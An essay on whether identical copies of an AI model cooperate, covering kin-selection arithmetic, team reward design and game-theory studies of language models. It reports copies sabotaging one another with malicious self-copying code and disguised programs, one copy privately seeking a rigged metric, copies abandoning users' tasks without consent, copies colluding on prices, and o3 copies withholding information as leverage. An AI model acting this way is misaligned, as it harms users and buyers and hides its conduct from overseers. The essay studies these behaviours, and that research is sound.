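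Copies with *r* above 2/3 always do better by cooperating, and copies with *r* below 1/4 always do better by defecting. Between those values, each copy does best by doing the opposite of the other. At *r* = 1/2, the relatedness of full siblings, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1.5. The game is stable when one copy cooperates and the other defects, but each would rather be the defector.

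Identical copies in identical contexts have a particular difficulty here, because they have no way to decide which of them should give way. Each can only choose at random. The stable probability of cooperating is then

(4*r* − 1)/(1 + *r*)

which is 2/3 when *r* is 1/2. Both copies cooperate in four games out of nine, one exploits the other in another four, and both defect in the ninth. They average about 2.6 points each, compared with 3 if they always cooperated. So two copies can each count the other's points at half the value of their own and still exploit each other almost half the time.

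(All of this takes the other copy's choice as fixed. A copy that expects the other to reason its way to the same choice may have a separate reason to cooperate, even if *r* is zero.)

The calculation doesn't involve the weights. A company could tell both copies to ignore each other's points, or to maximise the total, without changing the weights at all. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead defines the relatedness of machines by their tasks and goals, and replaces offspring with the rate at which the machines complete those tasks.

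### How training could set *r*

Developers can make a copy take another copy's success into account through instructions or through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Most such training isn't designed for teams. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) notes that developers mostly train language models to follow instructions and complete tasks over many turns, and that these objectives don't isolate how a message contributes to a team's decision. If a model has only worked alone in training, its scores have neither rewarded nor punished how it treats a copy.

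If two copies instead train side by side, what they learn depends on how the developer scores them. In the earlier example, an hour of computing time was worth 3 units to the writing agent and 5 to the testing agent. If the developer scores each copy on its own result, taking the hour raises the writer's score by 3, so training makes taking it more likely. The tester loses 5, but its low score discourages only the tester's own actions. The model therefore learns to take the hour, even though both copies' experience goes into the same weights. If the developer gives both copies the sum of their scores, taking the hour earns 3 and leaving it for the tester earns 5, so the model learns to leave it.

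OpenAI trained copies of one network both as teammates and as opponents in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. Five copies of the network, with identical weights, controlled a team's five heroes, and an extra input told each copy which hero it had. In 80% of the training games, the opposing team also used the latest version of the network, so ten copies with the same weights played five against five. The developers subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own, so copies on opposite sides had nothing to gain by helping one another.

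Within a team, the developers could adjust how much the heroes' rewards depended on one another. They called the setting "team spirit", written τ, and gave each hero

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

The developers started with τ at 0.2 so that the network could learn which of a hero's own actions led to rewards. The heroes learned to steal kills from their teammates. As the developers raised τ, the heroes began to fight together and rescue one another. The network had also had more practice by then, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the change is consistent with the arithmetic. With five heroes, each teammate's reward counts τ/(5 − 4τ) times as much as a hero's own, so *r* is about 0.05 when τ is 0.2. τ would have to exceed 0.91 for *r* to exceed 2/3, the level above which cooperation is always the better choice in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

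The finished system beat the world champions 2–0. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although Berner and colleagues' count of wins includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Copies with the same weights can cooperate very well after a developer has trained them to.

Developers who train teams of language models make the same choice. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a local reward plus a team reward weighted by α. For a team of a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the finished program passes. *s³* (2026) uses only a team reward, which gives every message, move and private thought of every member the same score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also uses a single collective reward, but reports that few methods train every agent on such a reward unchanged. The others train only the planning agent or estimate each agent's contribution.

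These decisions are separate from whether the agents share weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares three training schemes, each of which can be used with either one shared model for the whole team or a separately trained version for each role.

When agents share a reward, one that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. The signal also gets noisier as the team grows, because each agent's reward includes the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested an alternative in 21 teams of nine agents. Within each team, some copies learned from the shared reward, while others with the same starting weights and prompts learned from an estimate of how much the team would have lost without them. The copies that learned from the estimate improved faster in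 24 of 30 comparisons.

Individual credit of this kind doesn't have to set copies against one another. A copy's actions don't affect what the team would have achieved without it, so the copy can raise its credit only by improving the team's result. Under a winner-take-all reward, a copy can also gain by making a teammate lose. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients* calculated exact outcomes for eight small systems, and winner-take-all rewards led to worse results than shared ones in all eight.

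Even a fully shared reward doesn't guarantee a shared goal, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. A model that learned to help its teammates in one game may have acquired a general concern for other copies, or only a habit that works in that game.

### Relatedness written into the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built kinship into the reward directly. They gave each learning agent a "genotype", which is simply a list of numbers, and measured the similarity *h* of two agents as the share of positions at which their lists match. The lists [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0] have a similarity of 3/4. After each game, an agent received its own payoff plus *h* times its opponent's. In a game where cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*, cooperation then pays whenever *hb*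 exceeds *c*. (There is only one threshold here because the cost and the benefit are the same whatever the other player does.)

In Rosseau and colleagues' first experiment, 64 agents each had a different genotype of six genes, with two variants of each gene, so that every possible combination appeared once. All the agents played one another. They could recognise an opponent, but they couldn't see its genotype or remember its earlier moves. Each agent learned by trial and error whether to cooperate with each opponent, and they came to cooperate with those whose similarity to them was greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what an agent loses by cooperating and *b* is what its opponent gains. If the agent loses 1 and the opponent gains 2, it cooperates with opponents that match it at four or more of the six genes. This happened whether the agents began as cooperators or defectors. When the researchers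 removed the opponent's payoff from the reward, all the agents learned to defect.

The second experiment placed agents in eight communities of eight, and all the agents in a community had the same genotype. The agents couldn't recognise one another, so each had to learn a single choice for all its neighbours. They cooperated more when fewer of their links led outside the community and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. With purely individual rewards they still cooperated somewhat, but less, even though each agent had seven clones in its community.

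These results follow closely from the design, because Rosseau and colleagues put similarity into the reward and the agents learned to maximise that reward. The experiments are good evidence that very simple learners can find Hamilton's threshold by trial and error, but they give no reason to think similar agents will cooperate when the reward doesn't depend on their similarity.

Hamilton's relatedness also isn't quite the same as *h*. It measures how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene. Two agents drawn at random from the 64 match at half their genes on average, so a pair with an *h* of 1/2 is no more alike than strangers and has zero relatedness in Hamilton's sense. Natural selection wouldn't favour help between them, for the reason Dawkins gave about members of the same species. The reward still favours help if the benefit is more than twice the cost, because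 a designer can reward any behaviour.

Rosseau and colleagues also plan a larger simulated world. To save computing, they suggest running all the agents on one neural network, with each agent's genotype included in the input. Every agent would then have the same weights, but the similarity in their rewards could be anything from 0 to 1. Rosseau's team imagines a type A that shares 60% of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20% with each other. When food is scarce, B and C might learn to attack each other while both cooperate with A, even though all three would have the same weights if they ran on the shared network.

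### When the premise holds

The second premise is true of fresh copies with an impartial goal. If training has given a model the aim that its users' software works, every new copy starts with that aim. Fresh copies therefore agree more closely than people usually do. Two colleagues who both want "a good product" may have different products in mind, but two fresh copies interpret the phrase with the same weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies that care only about the total payoff have an *r* of 1, and they cooperate.

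Selfish goals may also be weaker in copies than in animals. Animals evolved to survive and breed, whereas a copy that the company deletes after an hour can't use the credit it has won. This is not conclusive, because training on individual scores can produce selfish grabbing without concern for the future, as it did in Dota. Language models also learn from text by people who care very much about getting credit.

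The company can make cooperation more likely by telling all three of its agents to get the payment feature working and keep customers satisfied, instead of giving each a separate target. The agents might still disagree about who should have the hour of computing time, because each has seen only its own part of the work. But that would be a disagreement about facts, which they could settle by exchanging messages.

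The company may still not want its agents to share every goal. Hebbar notes that models with a common training history might have similar *misaligned* goals, ones their developers didn't intend, which would make them more inclined to coordinate. A shared goal can cause problems without being sinister. Suppose the writing agent and the testing agent both want the payment feature to ship on Friday. They fully share this impartial goal, and it gives the tester a reason to keep quiet about a security hole. The company would be safer with a tester that has the indexical goal "I am the one who finds the flaw", even though that tester would be a worse teammate for the writer.

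## Would copies with selfish goals cooperate because they reason alike?

Two copies that care only about their own points have no shared interest to make them cooperate. Such copies defect in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, but that result assumes the other copy's choice is fixed. A copy that knows it is facing a copy might reason that the other, with the same weights and the same problem, will probably make the same decision. Then the likely outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect, and both copies prefer the first.

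If this reasoning works, copies could cooperate without caring about one another. It requires only the first premise of the kinship argument, that copies would act the same way in the same situation, and not the second, that they have the same interests.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma between two copies is known as the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. The payoffs are again 3 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. Let *p* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected points are then

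cooperate: 3*p*

defect: *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is worth more than defecting when 7*p* is greater than 5, so *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. If the copies choose alike nine times out of ten, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. If they choose alike only half the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 points and defecting 3.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality* in 1983. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already connected it to an older puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and you also get a million if a predictor has foreseen that you would leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that the best way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of them in a replica of their predicament and see what it does. The other player in a prisoner's dilemma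 is already something like that replica. The two problems differ only in their payoffs, which determine how accurate the replica has to be. With a million at stake against a thousand, a predictor that is right 50.05% of the time is enough.

Judging *p* by how often two copies have agreed in the past can lead to an overestimate. Suppose each copy defects in 99 games out of 100 and cooperates in the other because of a random choice of words. They agree 98% of the time. But when one cooperates, the other still defects 99 times out of 100, so cooperating is worth 0.03 points on average and defecting 1.04. The better choice depends on how likely the other copy is to cooperate if this one does, compared with how likely it is if this one defects, and a record of two copies that nearly always defect contains almost no information about that.

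### The causal reply

Whether a high *p* is a reason to cooperate depends on which theory of rational choice is right, which has long been disputed. According to *evidential decision theory*, you should choose the action you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, given everything that choice indicates about the world. According to *causal decision theory*, only an action's effects count.

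A causal reasoner accepts that the copies will probably choose alike but defects anyway, because its choice can't affect the other copy's, and defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. Cooperating would be evidence that the other copy will cooperate too, but wouldn't cause it to.

Evidential reasoners answer that two of them playing each other score 3 points each, while two causal reasoners score 1 each. Causal reasoners reply that each evidential reasoner had a partner who was going to cooperate, and so could have scored 5 by defecting.

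Lewis did not think the resemblance was a reason to cooperate, and Leslie (1991) criticises him for not following his own points to their conclusion. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves and a double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at one here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it ensures results as well as real causation does. But his case depends on the double being perfect, so that it *could not fail* to throw. With a *p* of 80%, the other copy can fail, so one copy's choice does not ensure the other's.

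Repetition can also give causal reasoners a motive to cooperate, because defecting today may provoke a defection tomorrow. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) therefore concludes that defecting, as causal reasoning recommends, is right in a single game, but cooperating is right in one that repeats indefinitely.

A company that runs copies needs to know how its model reasons, even if it leaves the philosophical question open, and training can change that reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on this game moved Kimi, a Moonshot AI model, towards causal decision theory. We would expect this if the training scored each copy on its own points, as in the earlier example of the hour of computing time.

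### Cooperation that depends on visible similarity

Even a causal reasoner can accept one version of the argument. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Before choosing, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. It cooperates only if that number is no greater than a threshold set in the program.

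In one of their examples, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each program measures a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both people set their thresholds at 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate. If one person lowers hers to 0.9, her program measures a difference of 0.1 plus the error, so it cooperates 80% of the time. The other program's measurement also includes the 0.1 gap, so it cooperates only 90% of the time. On average, her program's defections gain her 0.2 points, but the other program's defections lower her score by 0.3. She ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3, so she does best to keep her threshold at 1.

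Cooperation here depends on ordinary cause and effect, because making a program more selfish makes it less similar to the other program, which then reacts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single suitable number describing the programs' similarity can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code would support. When they trained neural networks to play this way, networks that started from random weights and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first practised cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents found partly cooperative solutions.

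Similarity can sustain cooperation between selfish agents when someone measures it reliably and the measure detects a change towards selfishness. Comparing weights alone is a poor measure because it shows no difference between two copies with the same weights, even if only one has been instructed to defect.

### Models that receive a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models use such a number. The researchers gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and told each to maximise its own points. The prompt also said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, where similarity meant how alike the two are in how they reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and each model answered ten times at each level.

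Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven answers out of ten, then went back to defecting as the score approached 100%.

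The payoffs here were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If X is the probability that the two agents choose alike, cooperating earns more points on average than defecting once X exceeds 75%. The models more often assumed that the other agent would copy their choice with probability X and otherwise defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation enough to bring that threshold down to 20% or less, the versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma in the study switched to cooperating at similarity scores between 10% and 30%. This suggests that they were doing something like the calculation above, not just cooperating because they saw the word "similar". Their written reasoning also fits this, since they argued from their own points throughout, hardly ever from the total for both players, and used superrational arguments more often as the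 score rose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to give the causal reply.

Other results cast doubt on the quality of the reasoning. When Kundu and colleagues described the same score as a percentage of *difference*, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude not at all. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing the two agents' random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how either plays the game. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

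Cooperation also became harder with a third player. If two other agents each independently match your choice with probability 1/2, both match it only a quarter of the time. In a three-player game where everyone gains if all contribute, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, Claude stopped cooperating altogether, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. This problem is likely to be worse for a company that runs thousands of copies.

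In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is an important difference from kinship. Hamilton's rule favours helping a clone because of the genes it carries, however it behaves, whereas these models responded to a prediction about behaviour.

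### Games between real copies

In their main experiment, Kundu and colleagues only stated the similarity score in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had independent copies of the same model play each other, in about 53,000 games with 13 models. The copies played one round without messages or shared memory, and each was told that the others ran the same model.

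The researchers scored each game from −1, the worst possible total for both players, to 1, the best. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. A score of zero matches the total at the worst Nash equilibrium in which both play the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual defection.

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above zero in nearly every two-player game. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did as well or nearly as well in four types, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the 11 smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

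Those positive scores are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem. The score is based on the two players' combined payoff, which is also higher when one copy exploits the other than when both defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a game in which one copy gets 5 and the other gets nothing would score 0.75. Copies that tossed a coin would average about 0.62. Sinishaw and colleagues used other payoffs, so these figures don't transfer exactly, but copies could score 0.5 without having reasoned their way to cooperation. The experiment also had no comparison group of models that didn't know they were facing copies, so it can't show how much knowing this helped.

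The clearest result is that performance depended on the kind of game. Copies did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, because the same reasoning led them to the same choice. When players gained by choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. Identical copies again had no obvious way to decide which of them should give way. The two commercial models avoided this failure, but they ran under different settings, so the researchers can't attribute the gap to ability alone. The commercial models didn't play the games between teams of two or three agents each, where most of the smaller models scored below zero once there were three actions to choose from.

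*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with a simpler test that people could also take. Players responded to open-ended prompts, such as to name a city, and were rewarded for either matching another player's answer or differing from it. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing was rewarded, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models often explained correctly that they needed an obscure answer, then chose the same obscure answer. They gave different answers more often when the researchers told them to write out a long list and pick from it at random. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average.

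Neither game involves a temptation to exploit anyone, so the results are evidence about how alike copies are, not whether they will be kind to each other. They show that *p* can be well below 1 even for copies with the same prompt, and how much it depends on the question.

A third study, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), had models play a game in which they could gain by letting others contribute. Each player received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and could keep them or put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With two players, each point in the pot returns 0.8 to each player, so the giver loses 0.2, but both gain if both give. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent", and others that they were playing a model with their own name.

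In the first two experiments, Long and Teplica told models that they were playing themselves, when in fact GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. Being told this changed what a model gave by up to 4 points a round, but not in a consistent direction. When both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o gave about 2.3 points less on average to a supposed copy. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it gave about 3 points more. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models whom they were playing, the effects shrank and several changed sign.

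Only the third experiment used real copies, four at a time. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when the prompt used their own name, as did selfish copies of Qwen3. Selfish copies of Llama 4 gave less and began to defect earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant difference, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons overall were significant. The models are now old and the game is small, as Long and Teplica acknowledge. Still, recognising a copy doesn't reliably make models cooperate more, and a change of wording can reverse the effect.

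### Acting alike without cooperating

The twin argument for cooperation depends on each copy taking its likeness to the others into account. Likeness alone favors neither cooperation nor defection. Copies that all reason evidentially will cooperate when *p* is high, but copies that all reason causally will defect even then.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the second outcome. Anthropic, which develops Claude, let copies of its models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic doesn't give the number of games or the copies' reasons, so this is more an observation than a measurement. But the copies defected even though they met every condition of the twin argument and also had repeated play and a way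 to make agreements.

Anthropic's other experiments show how closely copies can resemble one another. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two programming projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

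This can do real damage when copies share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with finite capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each agent ran a program that asked for a place for its own jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. This can happen without any agent being hostile, because asking often is sensible for one agent in a quiet queue but fails badly when every agent does it. By the twin argument, each agent should hold back, since an agent that asks 30 times a second should expect the others to do so too.

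Copies sometimes do cooperate, in ways that harm people outside the group. Anthropic set up markets with three to eight sellers, all with the same costs and each instructed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the sellers began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. These copies were trustworthy in the first sense, because they didn't undercut each other, but not in the second, because their buyers paid more. The experiment doesn't establish that identical weights caused the collusion, because Anthropic reports no comparison with a market of different models, and human sellers also match prices they can see.

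Agents can also become alike by copying what they see. De Marzo (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of agents that all run the same model. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. The researchers then pick one agent at a time, show it everyone's current choice and ask it to choose again. Nobody tells the agents to agree, and they don't remember earlier rounds, yet many groups reach a consensus. The group size at which they can still do so depends on the model. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus with 1,000, the largest group in the study, according to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. De Marzo told Öz that this kind of consensus is a basic ingredient of coordination, but does not show that agents can work together on complex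 tasks. The study also did not test whether selfish agents would cooperate, because the choices carried no reward or penalty and neither option was right.

When the options do matter, conformity can carry a group away from what its members would choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They found that the probability of an agent choosing opinion A follows

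*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B, *β* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the model's bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 95% of the group holds B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member is biased towards A.

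More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for ChatGPT. A temporary push can be enough to make it happen. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, on a question about classifying people by gender identity or biological sex. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On renewable energy, a group of the same size returned to its original opinion even after 225 such agents had joined and left. The experiments tested opinions, not actions, and the agents saw only a tally, with no arguments. But if a few of a company's agents start hiding errors and the others can see it, the same pull would draw the others towards doing so too.

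### Why *p* falls as contexts diverge

The twin argument is strongest for exact copies, which working teams rarely contain. Kundu and colleagues say an exact copy would need the same base model, the same numerical compression of its weights, the same surrounding software and the same instructions, so identical weights alone are not enough. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model agreed less often when given different personas, based on the people in their study. Anthropic likewise expects agents in the real world to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different backgrounds and so different contexts.

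A simple model shows how small differences add up. Suppose that each document that only one of two copies has read has a 1% chance of separating their decisions. Once separated, the copies match only by chance, half the time. After *n* such documents,

*p* = ½ + ½ × 0.99^*n*

The company's writing agent has read forty files of code and its complaints agent forty angry letters, so *n* is 80 and *p* is about 72%, just above the threshold of 5/7. Five more documents would bring *p* below the threshold. The 1% figure is invented, and most documents don't affect any particular choice, but a single instruction could separate two copies at once.

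A copy also has to estimate *p* using only what is in its own context. It may not know what the other copy has read, or whether the other realises it is dealing with a copy. If it suspects that the other's instructions favour defection, it has a reason to defect first, and the other copy can reason the same way.

Most workplace conflicts aren't symmetrical either. In the dispute over an hour of computing time, the writer can take the hour or leave it, while the tester can ask for it, wait or do without. It isn't clear which of the tester's options counts as "the same choice" as leaving the hour alone, so the writer can't infer much about the tester's behaviour from its own. The agents could fix this by agreeing on a general rule, such as giving the hour to whoever needs it more. Each could then take its own willingness to follow the rule as evidence about the other's. But the rule depends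 on honest reports of need, and a selfish copy has a reason to exaggerate, as its twin will too if it reasons alike.

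## What do copies do when their instructions conflict?

Copies at work usually have different instructions, and following one copy's instructions sometimes means undoing another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of one model worked on the same program for users who wanted different things. These copies had real tools and could damage one another's work, unlike the players in the previous section's games.

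### Three copies and one program

Anthropic gave each of three copies its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and put a Python backend, the part of a program that users don't see, on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Each copy had to rewrite the backend in a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript in the runs that Anthropic quotes). Nobody told the copies about one another. Anthropic did this 120 times with each model, watching the copies for four hours each time.

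The users had asked only for a rewrite, but copies of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They kept shutting down one another's programs, took away one another's access to the shared machine, and released malicious code that could copy itself. Some disguised their programs as another copy's or as routine maintenance.

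At first, each copy wrongly suspected the others of trying to stop it. Each of the three had come to the machine because a user had asked it to rewrite the program. A copy could have guessed this from its own case, much as a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma predicts the other's choice from its own. Once the copies began sabotaging one another, the suspicion became accurate.

### How the conflicts ended

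Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One copy ended the conflict by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All but one copy refused to take any further part |
| Truce | All three copies agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The four hours ran out first |

Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

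In many of the truces, the copies realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy locked out the others, then undid this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so a truce doesn't mean that the copies behaved well throughout. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force faster and aren't reliably better at settling conflicts.

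In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest in which they compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the code. Even a copy that cares only about its own instructions can have reason to agree. Let *w* be the probability that continued fighting ends with one of the three versions working. If the copies are evenly matched, each has a *w*/3 chance of getting its own version by fighting and a 1/3 chance in a fair contest. The contest is better for all of them whenever *w* is less than 1.

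The choice of test can change this. Suppose Rust would win a speed contest 80% of the time and each of the other two languages would win 10%. The other copies then gain from the contest only if *w*/3 is less than 0.1, so *w* must be below 30%. In one run, the copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

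The same calculation doesn't explain why the losers kept the agreement. After Rust won, a copy that cared only about its own instructions had nothing to lose by fighting again, but the losers still gave up their users' tasks. This was good cooperation in the first sense of trust, because the copies stopped working against one another. It was much less reassuring in the second sense, because two users lost the version they had asked for in a contest they hadn't agreed to. When copies stop and call a human, the users can still decide. Anthropic counts both endings as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the users had a say.

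### Same weights, different tasks

The experiment shows that identical weights don't prevent conflict. If Anthropic had swapped the instructions at the start, the copy that fought for Rust would presumably have fought for Go. The copies behaved very much alike, which supports the first premise of the kinship argument, that copies have the same dispositions. But one disposition they shared was to persist with an assigned task when something got in the way, and this brought them into conflict. The second premise, that the same dispositions mean the same interests, fails because "do what my user asks" is an indexical goal, so what it requires depends on which copy has it.

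The results don't show how copies would treat a rival they knew to be a copy. In the passages Anthropic quotes, the copies call one another "peers" and, in one case, "real colleagues", but none of them mentions that the others run on the same model. A copy of Mythos Preview used the phrase "real colleagues" while weighing whether to lock the others out, which suggests that it thought it might be dealing with people. Anthropic doesn't report whether any copy recognised another as a copy.

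Anthropic also didn't run the test with three different models. Copies may reach a truce more easily than different models would because they interpret an apology or a proposal in the same way, or sharing weights may make no difference. Testing mixed teams would help show which is true.

The three tasks were incompatible, and the copies had to discover one another. Because this setting was designed to produce conflict, a company can't use the results to estimate how often its own agents will conflict. The situation is still plausible, since Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use.

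Anthropic suspects that truces depend partly on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do, and it attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their repeated failure to do so. *Trilemma* (2026) offers a little support from another model, GLM-5.3-flash. In its scenario, two agents work for two data scientists, and each agent has a private reason to keep its own data scientist away from a colleague called Bob. In two of the four runs the study examines closely, each agent admitted to having a reason that wasn't about the work, and they agreed to take the problem to someone else together. In the other two, the agents never acted on the possibility that the other was avoiding Bob too. Four runs are far too few to establish a cause, but the agents that cooperated most also considered each other's motives most readily.

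### Copies that withhold free help

Conflicting instructions can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model the same instruction to cooperate and maximise the total revenue of an imaginary company. They divided 100 pieces of information among the copies. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other copies held. A public directory showed which copy held each piece.

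A copy that sent a piece of information also kept it, and it could send as many messages as it liked. Submitting a finished task added $10,000 to a copy's revenue, while sending information did not change the sender's revenue. The best policy was therefore to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

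Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. To find out why a team fell short, they then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested all the missing pieces, so the copies only had to answer and submit. In the other, the system answered every request, so the copies only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the 204 tasks:

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
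|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Every team consisted of identical copies with identical instructions, but scores ranged from 6% to 79% of the maximum. So we can predict little about how well a team will cooperate just from knowing that its members share weights, because cooperation depends a great deal on which weights they share.

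OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of deliberate withholding. It completed 95% of the possible tasks when the system answered requests on its behalf, so it was capable of the work. But 39% of the private notes its copies wrote before acting contained language about withholding, leverage or putting themselves first. One copy wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

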